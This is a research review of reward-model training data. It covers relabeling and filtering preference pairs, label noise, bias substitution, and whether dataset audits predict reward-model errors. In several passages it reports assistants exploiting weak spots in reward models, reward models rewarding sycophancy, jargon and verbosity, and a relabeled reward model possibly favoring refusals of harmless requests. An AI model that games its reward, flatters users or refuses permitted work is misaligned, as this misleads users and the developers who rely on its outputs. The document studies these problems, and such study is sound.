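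The repaired model is also wrong on more than half of the safety questions. Some of the flipped votes may have been reasonable, such as the vote for the dark comedy about a plane crash. A developer should check whether the new reward model also favors refusing harmless requests.

The same flips change Arena's rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Elo ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A 50-point lead means an expected win rate of about 57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro.

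The gain from influence functions was much smaller. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* used about 8,500 pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between two summaries of the same text. The researchers estimated how much each training pair would hurt accuracy on 100 validation pairs, removed the worst ones, and retrained a one-billion-parameter model from the same starting point. Removing 10% of the pairs raised accuracy by 1.5%, the largest gain at any removal level. This beat random removal, but the gain over the full dataset wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy measured on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

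The model received only the summaries, because the original texts had been discarded to save computing time. It couldn't assess a summary's accuracy, so a correct label that depended on accuracy would have looked arbitrary. The method might work better with the original texts included.

Removing the 30% of pairs that seemed most helpful lowered accuracy to about 56% when the pairs were selected with influence functions, and to chance when they were selected with the simpler estimate. These losses were far larger than the gains from removing pairs that seemed harmful.

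The Arena flips probably had a larger effect because the flagged pairs shared one fault, and the test measured that fault. Scattered errors partly cancel out, so removing them helps less.

Lin and colleagues removed close calls instead of likely errors. Their argument starts from the fact that most pairs get only one label. If 70% of people prefer response A, a single label records the preference as 100%. Estimating the true share to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 80 labels for that pair. They therefore look for pairs in which one label is already a good approximation. If p is the share of people who prefer the chosen response, they put the average squared error in the loss at

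[variance of p + (1 − average p)²] × average of (reward gap)².

The first factor is small when p is high and similar across pairs. But the formula treats p and the reward gap as independent, although the gap determines p under the Bradley–Terry model. For one pair, the error is (1 − p)² × gap², which is 0 when people are evenly divided, peaks at a gap of about 1.3, and then falls. The slope of the loss supports their conclusion better, because using one label instead of the true shares changes the slope by 1 − p, which shrinks steadily as agreement rises.

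They trained a reward model on all the data, measured the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest differences. The filter can therefore keep a pair even when the model scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one. To interpret the differences, they had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. GPT-4's judgments matched fewer than half of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, and 83% in the fifth with the largest.

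Filtering did not clearly improve the reward model's accuracy on test pairs, which was similar to that of models trained after random removal. Its "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the response people chose, did rise. This average can rise when the model's scores spread further apart, even if the model ranks no more pairs correctly.

### Leaving labels out during training

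Pan and colleagues don't delete anything before training. Their method, SelectiveRM, decides at each training step which labels to ignore, using a version of optimal transport. It matches labels with the model's predictions, and the cost of matching label i with prediction j is

squared distance between the two texts' embeddings + loss of prediction j on label i.

SelectiveRM has to match only a set share of the labels, rather than all of them as in ordinary optimal transport, so it leaves out the ones that match worst.

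Suppose a batch contains five nearly identical refusals, four labeled safe and one labeled unsafe, and the model gives each a 90% chance of being safe. Matching a "safe" label with one of these predictions adds a penalty of about 0.1, while matching the "unsafe" label adds 2.3. The method could match the "unsafe" label with a response the model considers unsafe, but the two texts would be far apart, so ignoring the label gives the lowest penalty.

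To set the share to leave out, Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab's noise estimate for the dataset:

| Dataset | Labeled by | Items | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
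| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

These shares are an unreliable guide to how much data to ignore, because they come from labels on single responses rather than pairs. On HH-RLHF, the method would leave out well over a third of the data. Other detectors can also give very different estimates. Cleanlab flagged about 6% of UltraFeedback, while Djuhera and colleagues found that 20–30% of the dataset's labels conflicted with the scores of the reward model they used.

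Pan and colleagues needed labels they could treat as correct, so they tested SelectiveRM on the three datasets with the lowest estimates. They turned each dataset's ratings into high and low labels, flipped 20% of the training labels, and left the test labels unchanged. They trained a small network on embeddings from an existing reward model. SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

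The best of 15 existing methods for noisy labels reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so SelectiveRM's advantage is small. Most of SelectiveRM's gain over ordinary training seems to come from leaving labels out. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a version of it that left labels out but ignored the distance between texts also reached 0.062.

The results show that the method can handle errors that researchers added at a fixed rate, but not whether it would help with the original labels in HH-RLHF or SHP, where the estimated noise is highest. Pan and colleagues warn that the method may fail if the errors follow a pattern that looks like a real preference.

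### Assistants trained with the new reward models

Test accuracy doesn't always show whether a reward model will lead to a better assistant. Lin and colleagues used their reward models to train assistants with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 compared the assistants' responses with the ones people had chosen in 512 HH-RLHF test pairs. The table shows each assistant's win rate, with the share of pairs kept in parentheses.

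| Base model | All pairs | Random removal | Close calls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

These are the best results from several levels of each kind of removal, so luck may have raised both. The comparison between them is still fair, and removing close calls did better by 6 to 9 points. It also beat random removal at nearly every level tested. The choice of test pairs alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 2 points, and differences between training runs add to that uncertainty.

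This is some of the best evidence for filtering, but it is weaker because GPT-4 was the judge. The filter tended to keep pairs whose labels matched GPT-4's preferences, so the assistants may have improved partly by moving closer to those preferences. A test with human judges would help settle this.

Pan and colleagues trained assistants with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and had DeepSeek-V3 judge whether the assistants' responses to harmful prompts were safe. Compared with ordinary reward modeling, SelectiveRM raised the share of safe responses by 1.8 to 5.1 points for a Qwen model on three tests, and by 1.2 to 3.6 points for a Llama model. Training lasted only 20 steps, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if an assistant had longer to exploit the reward model.

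### Assistants trained directly on the pairs

Results from DPO are only indirect evidence about reward modeling. Lin and colleagues repeated their experiment with DPO on a Llama model. The win rate was 66.8% with all pairs, 62.2% with the best level of random removal, and 73.6% after the filter removed 40% of the pairs.

Djuhera and colleagues studied five open preference datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. They used an existing reward model to score both responses in every pair, and in four of the datasets its ranking differed from the label for 20–30% of pairs. Mismatches were less common for code, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easier to spot.

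Removing the disputed pairs from each dataset before DPO training raised the average score on 14 benchmarks in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The comparisons used two models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The benchmarks cover areas such as knowledge, math and code, so the scores don't depend on the reward model's ratings. But no comparison removed the same number of pairs at random, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right pairs.

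They also built a new dataset, UltraMix, by filtering and combining all five. They removed disputed pairs and badly written prompts, and made sure important kinds of task remained common. The final version has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets.

| Training data | Llama, average score | Qwen, average score |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
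| Mixture without disputed pairs | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Mixture without badly written prompts | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Mixture with prompt and task filters only | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix, with all three filters | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Removing disputed pairs improved each dataset separately, but oddly, the combined dataset still did worse than TuluDPO. The mix of tasks may explain this. The filtered mixture was especially weak at math, with a score of 13.8% on one benchmark compared with 22.7% for TuluDPO. An unfiltered mixture of the same five datasets would have been a better baseline, because it would separate the effect of filtering from the effect of combining.

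### Hard pairs and minority preferences

Filtering can remove useful pairs. The first version of UltraMix kept a pair only if the prompt was well written and the chosen response scored high overall and higher than the rejected one. Information-seeking prompts made up 48.6% of TuluDPO but only 28.5% of this version, and reasoning prompts fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. Both models were slightly worse at following instructions and writing code when trained on this version than when trained on TuluDPO.

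Djuhera and colleagues added 17,000 math and coding pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality. The last 3,000 raised the Llama model's average from 55.36 to 56.04. Filtering can do less damage if a developer filters each kind of task separately. Lin and colleagues did something similar by keeping the original ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs.

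Filtering can still remove hard pairs within a task. Lin and colleagues found that results on HH-RLHF generally got worse when they kept less than 50–60% of the pairs, and they suspect that the remaining preferences were too simple. Shi and colleagues similarly suggest that heavier filtering discards rare but informative cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Removing or relabeling flagged pairs can erase minority preferences. Suppose 70 people in 100 prefer a short answer and 30 prefer a long one, all sincerely. The best-fitting reward gap between the answers is ln(70/30), about 0.85. A filter that removes half of the minority votes raises it to ln(70/15), about 1.54. If the filter removes or flips all 30, the data look unanimous and no finite gap fits best. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly by majority taste, so its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, but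 reinforcement learning would push the assistant much harder toward short answers.

Giving suspicious pairs less weight harms minority preferences less than deleting the pairs, because the minority votes still influence training. SelectiveRM is also more flexible than deletion, since a label it ignores early in training can be used again once the model's predictions change. But it ignores labels that conflict with those of similar responses, so it can also ignore real minority preferences.

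Driss and colleagues weight Arena votes toward a target, so they don't need a fixed rule about which labels are suspicious, though people still have to choose the target. For pairs that might reflect a real disagreement, collecting more labels is safer than any of these methods.

### Filters with biases of their own

Most of these filters depend on a reward model, which may have learned the annotators' habits. Suppose the longer response won in 60% of pairs, and a trial model's predictions match 80% of the labels that favor the longer response but only 60% of those that favor the shorter one. If the developer keeps only the matching pairs, the longer response wins in 67% of them. A second round of filtering with the same match rates raises this to 73%.

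*DT2IT-MRM* (2026), which trains reward models for images and text, uses a loop of this kind. It first ranks pairs by how strongly the scores support their labels. Of the pairs whose labels the scores contradict, it flips the labels of the most strongly contradicted half. It then keeps only the pairs whose labels agree with its reward model, trains a new reward model on them, and filters the data again with the new model. This may remove many real errors, but nothing in the loop would correct a bias that the reward model shares with the data.

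Djuhera and colleagues acknowledge that their filter's biases may have affected their results. They compared it with a second reward model and reached similar conclusions. This suggests that the results don't depend on the quirks of one model, but it is weaker evidence against biases that many reward models share, such as a bias toward long answers.

Human labels can guide automatic relabeling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) started with 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People carefully checked a small set, using a search engine to verify facts and having code run to test it. Language models then relabeled other pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. The researchers focused this work on pairs similar to those their current reward model got wrong.

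The remaining tens of millions of pairs needed an automatic filter. With a single older reward model as the filter, people agreed with 69% of the labels it kept and 57% of the labels it flipped. Adding a reward model trained only on human-checked labels raised these figures to 86% and 92%.

The difference matters most for relabeling. If people's judgments are right, 100 flips by the older model correct 57 labels and introduce 43 errors, for a net gain of 14 correct labels. With the second model, the net gain is 84. Before flipping thousands of labels, a developer could have people judge 100 of the proposed flips without seeing the original labels.

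### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Even an accurate correction can have side effects once a developer trains an assistant. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with one of the Skywork reward models, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token in the response. They used three penalty levels, including zero, with four random seeds each.

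| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the assistant expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty made the answers shorter, as intended, but the assistant also became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before reinforcement learning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

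A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence, and the assistant's longer responses tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. Measure both features in standard deviations and assume they follow a normal distribution. With a moderate penalty for drifting from the original assistant, reinforcement learning changes average confidence by

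0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.

The rewards for length and confidence cancel out and leave the assistant's confidence unchanged. If the developer removes the reward for length, confidence rises by 0.5. If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the assistant's responses, confidence would rise by 0.5 whether or not the developer removed that reward. The effect of removing it therefore depends on which assistant the developer trains, even though the corrected reward model gives the same scores on any fixed set of test responses.

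Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version by constructing four starting models for which every score on a fixed test set is identical, even if the score uses people's true preferences. The same correction improves the first assistant without side effects, improves the second but shifts another bias, shifts that bias in the third without improving the assistant, and makes the fourth worse. The proof covers accuracy on RewardBench 2, so the Arena result alone can't show how an assistant trained with the relabeled votes would behave.

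Other evidence suggests that biases are often linked. In 14,375 responses to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault, those that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A reward model that penalizes length could therefore encourage sycophancy, although the length penalty in the experiment didn't change it significantly.

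These corrections all apply to the reward, not the dataset. Relabeling changes what a reward model learns, which is more complicated than subtracting a penalty, and it might cause more or less substitution. Min and colleagues' label flips at least show a similar risk, since they raised accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter response and lowered it on pairs where people preferred the longer one.

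Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to rule out that one bias had replaced another. Twelve found that the resulting assistant or its selected responses improved, but didn't track enough other biases.

The proposed remedy is to test the correction on responses that the reward model has helped to produce. A developer can use the reward model to pick the best of several responses, or for a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two different starting models, and then measure changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. This test can only detect substitution among the features measured, so the developer should choose them to suit the correction. For the relabeled Arena votes, they should include how often the assistant refuses harmless requests.

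## Whether dataset flaws forecast reward-model errors

A developer can check whether an audit found something important by repairing the dataset and retraining the reward model. Predicting the model's errors from the dataset would avoid the retraining. A forecast could be about a single pair (the model will get this comparison wrong), a kind of response (it will overrate lists) or a whole dataset (it will train a worse reward model than another dataset would). One kind of forecast can work where another fails. For example, a developer might know that a model will overrate long answers without knowing whether a different dataset would do better overall.

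### Single pairs

Verhoeven and colleagues studied which pairs a reward model gets right without having seen them, and which it gets right only after training on them. They used PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, which has about 137,000 pairs from 770 people. For each dataset, they trained the same one-billion-parameter reward model separately on 25 overlapping subsets. Each pair was in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They kept each annotator's pairs together, so a model tested on an unseen pair had not trained on any other choices by the same person.

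For each pair, they calculated

counterfactual memorization = average probability of the recorded choice when the pair is in training − the same average when it is held out.

If the models give a recorded choice an average probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.3 when trained without it, the pair's score is 0.6. The rest of the dataset favored the other response, so the models had to memorize this pair. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.85, the score is 0.05, and the models would have predicted the choice correctly without training on the pair. Most pairs were closer to the second case.

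To explain the scores, the researchers measured 84 features of each response, including its length, emotional tone, politeness and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' own records, such as who the annotator was and, in PRISM, which model wrote each response. They then trained a small neural network to predict the held-out probabilities from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. On pairs it hadn't trained on, the network explained 52% of the variance for PRISM and 38% for Community Alignment. Many of the errors therefore followed patterns that people can describe.

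However, the network's input included which response the annotator had chosen. If the reward models score long responses higher, they will tend to be wrong when the annotator chose the shorter one, and a network given that choice can predict those errors. For a new comparison without a label, it could at most predict which response the reward model will score higher. The network was also trained on other pairs from the same dataset, probably including pairs from the same annotators. Nobody has tested whether a network fitted to PRISM could predict errors on Community Alignment.

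One of the three patterns the analysis found is that the models memorized easy pairs. When PRISM participants rated one response far above the other, training on the pair made the models much more confident in the recorded choice. On pairs the models hadn't trained on, the size of the rating gap made little difference to their confidence except at the extremes. So an auditor can't assume that a reward model will get a comparison right because people found it easy. The training loss for PRISM included the rating gap, which may explain part of this, but the Community Alignment models showed a similar pattern without the gap in their loss.

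The reward models also memorized how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the strongest factor was which of the 21 language models had written the responses. The reward models learned to favor the language models that people usually favored, and did badly on unseen pairs where people chose a response from one they usually disliked. Favoring the popular models is partly reasonable, since a better language model should win more often. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all the responses, but the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in their English or their choice of topics that would explain the result.

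On unseen pairs, the models relied on simple rules, favoring responses that were longer, more complex and more compliant. They had to memorize the pairs in which a short answer or a refusal won. In PRISM, the pairs that required the most memorization often had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word. Predictions also got worse when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question.

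Each held-out average is noisy because it comes from only five training runs, and the associations don't show that a feature caused an error. The researchers trained for three epochs to study memorization, but accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one (65% against 63% on PRISM, and 72% against 69% on Community Alignment). A developer who stops earlier may therefore see less memorization. The main model was small, but scores from a smaller set of PRISM runs with a three-billion-parameter model correlated strongly with its scores.

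The choice of features may be another weak point. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders like those in WIMHF, but had difficulty reproducing the features that Movva and colleagues found. Many of their own features were nearly identical to each other, regardless of the embedding model and settings. An auditor who bases a forecast on such features should check that they reappear when the analysis is repeated.

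An auditor can measure most of the 84 features before training, but the researchers learned how much each one matters from 25 trained reward models. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *DynaCF* that scoring pairs too early can be harmful. They used fixed rules to rewrite each chosen response, changing its formatting, wordiness or tone but not its content. A pair scored high if the rewriting changed the reward gap a lot, and high-scoring pairs got less weight in training.

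Without weighting, a four-billion-parameter model was 69.0% accurate on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style and length of responses. Weighting by scores calculated before training lowered accuracy to 66.4%, and weighting by scores calculated once, after a short warm-up, lowered it to 67.7%. Accuracy rose to 73.1% when the scores were updated throughout training.

The researchers conclude that the risk of learning a shortcut depends on the model's current behavior as well as the data. But the early scores came from a reward model that hadn't yet learned to judge responses. The experiment shows that such a model predicts poorly, but it doesn't show that simple counts from the dataset would too.

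### Kinds of response

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared patterns of length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in the Skywork preference data with the biases of four reward models trained on it. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters.

In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, responses with list formatting beat those without it 65.5% of the time, and responses with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time. These figures alone don't show that people were rewarding lists or jargon, because responses with more jargon, for example, might also be longer or more accurate.

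The researchers therefore tested the models on counterfactual pairs, in which the two responses differ mainly in one feature. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each, adding more of the feature. The model then rewrote that version to remove the feature, so that both responses in the pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

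The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases overall. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for list formatting. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models, which means that people slightly favored responses with less of these features while the models clearly favored responses with more of them.

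The training data predicted the direction of the models' preferences for lists and jargon, but not which preference would lead to more errors. Lists had the larger skew in the data, but the models disagreed with people about them least often, because people also liked the versions with lists. Versions with jargon had won barely more than half of their comparisons in the data, yet the models disagreed with people about jargon more often than not. An audit that ranked the two by skew would therefore have given lists priority over jargon, even though jargon led to more errors.

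The auditor lacked people's opinion of each feature in isolation. An auditor could collect these opinions before training a reward model by making the counterfactual pairs and asking people to judge them. The auditor could then look for features that are more common in the dataset's preferred responses but that people disfavor when nothing else differs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn subtle skews in the data into much stronger preferences. Part of this effect may come from how the study measures preference. A 54.4% win rate for jargon in the training data corresponds to a reward gap of only ln(54.4/45.6), or 0.18. But if two versions of an answer would otherwise get the same score, a reward model that matches the training data exactly will score the one with jargon 0.18 higher every time, which counts as a 100% preference for jargon in the study's test.

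They also tested whether changing the data would change the biases. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs together with some Arena votes. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). It rose by about four or five points for lists and sycophancy, apparently because the new pairs overcorrected preferences that were already about as strong as people's, or weaker.

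This is good evidence that preference pairs can change a particular bias, but it doesn't show that the original skews caused the biases, which might also have come from the language models the reward models were built on. Because all four reward models shared one training set, the study also can't show whether a larger skew in the dataset produces a larger bias.

### Whole datasets

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) made an early attempt to compare whole preference datasets. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of Arena votes, and examined three properties.

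Dataset size was a poor guide to reward-model accuracy. More pairs usually improved accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset, but often not on RewardBench. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The topic of the pairs seemed to matter more than their number. UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety.

They also flipped labels at random and found that performance held up until 30–40% of labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 78.9% of that means an accuracy of 55%, so about three quarters of its advantage over guessing is gone. Keeping 95.4% means an accuracy of 67%, a much smaller loss.

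The study measured information content by using embeddings to determine how similar the two responses in each pair were. Training on pairs with dissimilar responses often helped the smallest model, but made little difference to models with a billion or more parameters.

An auditor can measure size and similarity without training a model, but measuring tolerance to noise requires training several reward models. None of the three reliably forecast reward-model accuracy, and four datasets are too few to find a measure that does, because a correlation between an audit score and accuracy would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

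Later theory suggests what to measure instead. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) doesn't assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It proves that training still brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to people's in KL divergence, with each comparison weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Any mismatch the model can't avoid will therefore tend to fall on rare comparisons.

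Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A, perhaps because each comparison draws attention to a different quality. No set of scores can reproduce all three results. If the dataset has many comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but almost none of C with A, the reward model will score A above B and B above C. It will then give A an 84% chance of beating C, although most people prefer C. An auditor could predict this error by counting the comparisons, but would need extra labels to find out whether people prefer A or C.

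Pukdee and colleagues also show that the number of pairs needed depends on the margin, which measures how decisively people prefer one response, and on connectivity, which measures how well the dataset's comparisons link the responses to each other. Estimating the margin requires either several labels per pair or a trained model.

More recently, Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 dataset, trained reward models on many public preference datasets and tested each model on seven benchmarks. A forecast based on dataset flaws would have to predict these results. Djuhera and colleagues audited three of the same datasets, and Pan and colleagues audited two.

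| Dataset | Items flagged by Cleanlab | Labels disputed by a reward model | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 6.09% | 20–30% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer | 3.58% | 20–30% | 61.7% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Not measured | Fewer | 61.6% |

Neither audit would have identified the best dataset for training a reward model. Cleanlab flagged a larger share of UltraFeedback than of HelpSteer, yet the reward model trained on UltraFeedback was better. Code-Preference-Pairs had the fewest disputed labels, but the model trained on it had the lowest average benchmark score, probably because code is a small part of what the benchmarks test. This comparison is rough because the numbers come from separate studies, which may have used different versions of the datasets. But it is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that, on broad tests, a dataset's subject matter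 can matter more than the share of its labels that look wrong.

Whether dataset flaws forecast reward-model errors also depends on the benchmark. A reward model trained on 100,000 Arena votes was right 69.4% of the time on a test of human preferences, compared with 64.4% for a model trained on UltraFeedback. On RM-Bench, the Arena model scored 58.4% and the UltraFeedback model scored 71.8%. The human preference test also consists of Arena votes, so it favors a model trained on votes from that site.

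Some effects of a dataset carry over from one model to another. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork, starting from five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With all five, the Tulu data gave better accuracy on factual questions, and the Skywork data gave better accuracy on safety and on recognizing answers that stayed on topic.

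| Training data (starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT) | Factuality | Safety | Staying on topic | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 74.3% | 81.1% | 71.3% | 62.3% |
| Skywork | 62.9% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 60.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 57.9% |

In math, by contrast, the starting model mattered more, and neither collection was consistently better. So a dataset may help predict where a reward model will be weak, at least in some areas. But the researchers noticed these patterns after training and didn't predict them from properties of the data.

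### What accuracy on new prompts measures

Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased prompts from real users. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Verhoeven and colleagues cite this drop as evidence that reward models do worse when a benchmark excludes prompts similar to their training data.

The drop can't show that. The researchers checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of assistants, not with the reward models' training data. They also made the questions harder and usually included three wrong responses instead of the old test's one. A reward model that ranks the right response above a single wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The extra wrong responses alone could therefore account for most of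 a 20-point drop.

To measure the effect of new prompts, a benchmark would have to hold format and difficulty constant and vary only how closely the prompts resemble the training data. An auditor could define resemblance in advance using the distance between prompt embeddings.

### From an accurate reward model to a better assistant

A reward model's accuracy matters mainly because it affects the assistant that the reward model helps to produce. Accuracy is strongly linked to the quality of the assistant's answers when the reward model only has to pick the best of several finished responses. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each question in seven tests, which included math, coding and factual questions, and let 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

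The link is much weaker for reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 of their reward models to train an assistant with PPO. Before PPO training, the assistant averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on preference pairs with DPO reached 60.3.

| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Assistant's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the assistant's own model family, with similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
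| Three weak ones from the same family | 6.1, 21.9 and 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Three built on a different instruction-tuned model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Very low accuracy predicted a worse assistant, though the researchers trained some reward models on reversed labels to get scores that low. Among the nine suitable reward models, a 19-point difference in accuracy did not visibly affect the assistant. The three most accurate models overall barely improved it, apparently because they came from a different model lineage than the assistant. The best reward model therefore depends on which assistant a developer wants to train, and an audit of the preference pairs alone can't account for that.

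The nine tests mostly measure skills such as math and following instructions, so they could easily miss an increase in the assistant's wordiness or sycophancy. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which could hide damage caused by training for too long. A flaw in the dataset might therefore affect the assistant more than these averages suggest.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models label responses from Llama 3.1 8B and used DPO to train a separate assistant on each set of labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in comparisons that included these assistants.

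The best predictor of an assistant's rating was the reward model's accuracy on other Arena votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures and prompt categories, so the best result would probably be weaker in a new experiment. The ratings were close together, with the top assistant expected to beat the bottom one only about 56% of the time. Four of the nine assistants had slightly lower ratings than the original Llama model.

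The researchers' predictions improved when they judged a reward model by its weaker categories of prompts instead of its average. They suggest that an assistant can exploit any weak area during training. If that is right, an auditor should focus more on the worst coverage gap than on average label quality. The evidence comes from the same nine models, so it is only suggestive.

### The missing experiment

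Most of these forecasts needed a trained model at some point.

| Forecast | What came from the dataset | What needed a trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Verhoeven and colleagues: errors on single pairs | Features of the responses, ratings, annotator records | Learning how much each feature matters |
| *DynaCF*: reliance on shortcuts | Rewritten responses | Scoring the pairs |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues: biases toward kinds of response | How often lists and jargon won | Measuring the biases |
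| Shen and colleagues: value of a dataset | Size, similarity of the responses | Measuring tolerance to noise |
| Djuhera and colleagues: doubtful labels | The labels | Disputing the labels |
| Malik and colleagues and Frick and colleagues: quality of the assistant | Nothing | Measuring accuracy |

The coverage bound by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to forecasting reward-model errors from the data alone, but it assumes a linear reward model. Nobody appears to have recorded audit scores for many datasets before training reward models on those datasets, then checked whether the scores predicted the models' failures.

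Such an experiment would need about 29 preference datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. The datasets would have to be reasonably independent, which is hard to achieve because many public collections reuse the same pairs. They would show whether the forecast works on data that nobody has manipulated. To test whether a flaw causes an error, the researchers could also make variants of one dataset, for example by changing how often the response with a list wins from 40% to 70% while keeping everything else the same.

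Before training, the researchers would publish a specific prediction for each dataset. For example, they might predict that a reward model trained on dataset 12 will prefer jargon in at least 70% of counterfactual pairs, or will do worse on legal questions than on medical ones. They would also choose the formula that turns audit scores into predictions in advance. Otherwise, with a dozen scores and a dozen kinds of failure, they could pick from 144 correlations, about seven of which would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

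They would then train reward models on every dataset with the same settings, using at least two starting models and several random seeds. With 30 datasets, two starting models and three seeds, that is 180 runs. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for their study, so 180 should be feasible. Liu and colleagues have already published benchmark scores for many public datasets. Anyone who uses those scores should record their predictions before looking at the scores, and would still have to test for specific biases.

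The forecasts should also have to beat simple alternatives, such as predicting that every reward model will have the average failure rate. A stronger alternative is to train a small trial model on 10% of each dataset and see where it fails. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 pairs were often enough to show what a dataset is good for, so the trial model could be hard to beat. If it forecasts failures just as well, a developer who only wants a forecast can skip the other audit scores, although they may still help explain a failure or decide which pairs to collect next.

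A version for single pairs would take much less work, because most of it is already done. Someone could take the network that Verhoeven and colleagues fitted to PRISM, limit it to the features that both datasets have, and use it without changes to predict the held-out errors on Community Alignment. If it explained much less than the 38% explained by a network fitted to Community Alignment, auditors would know that lessons from one dataset's errors may not apply to another.
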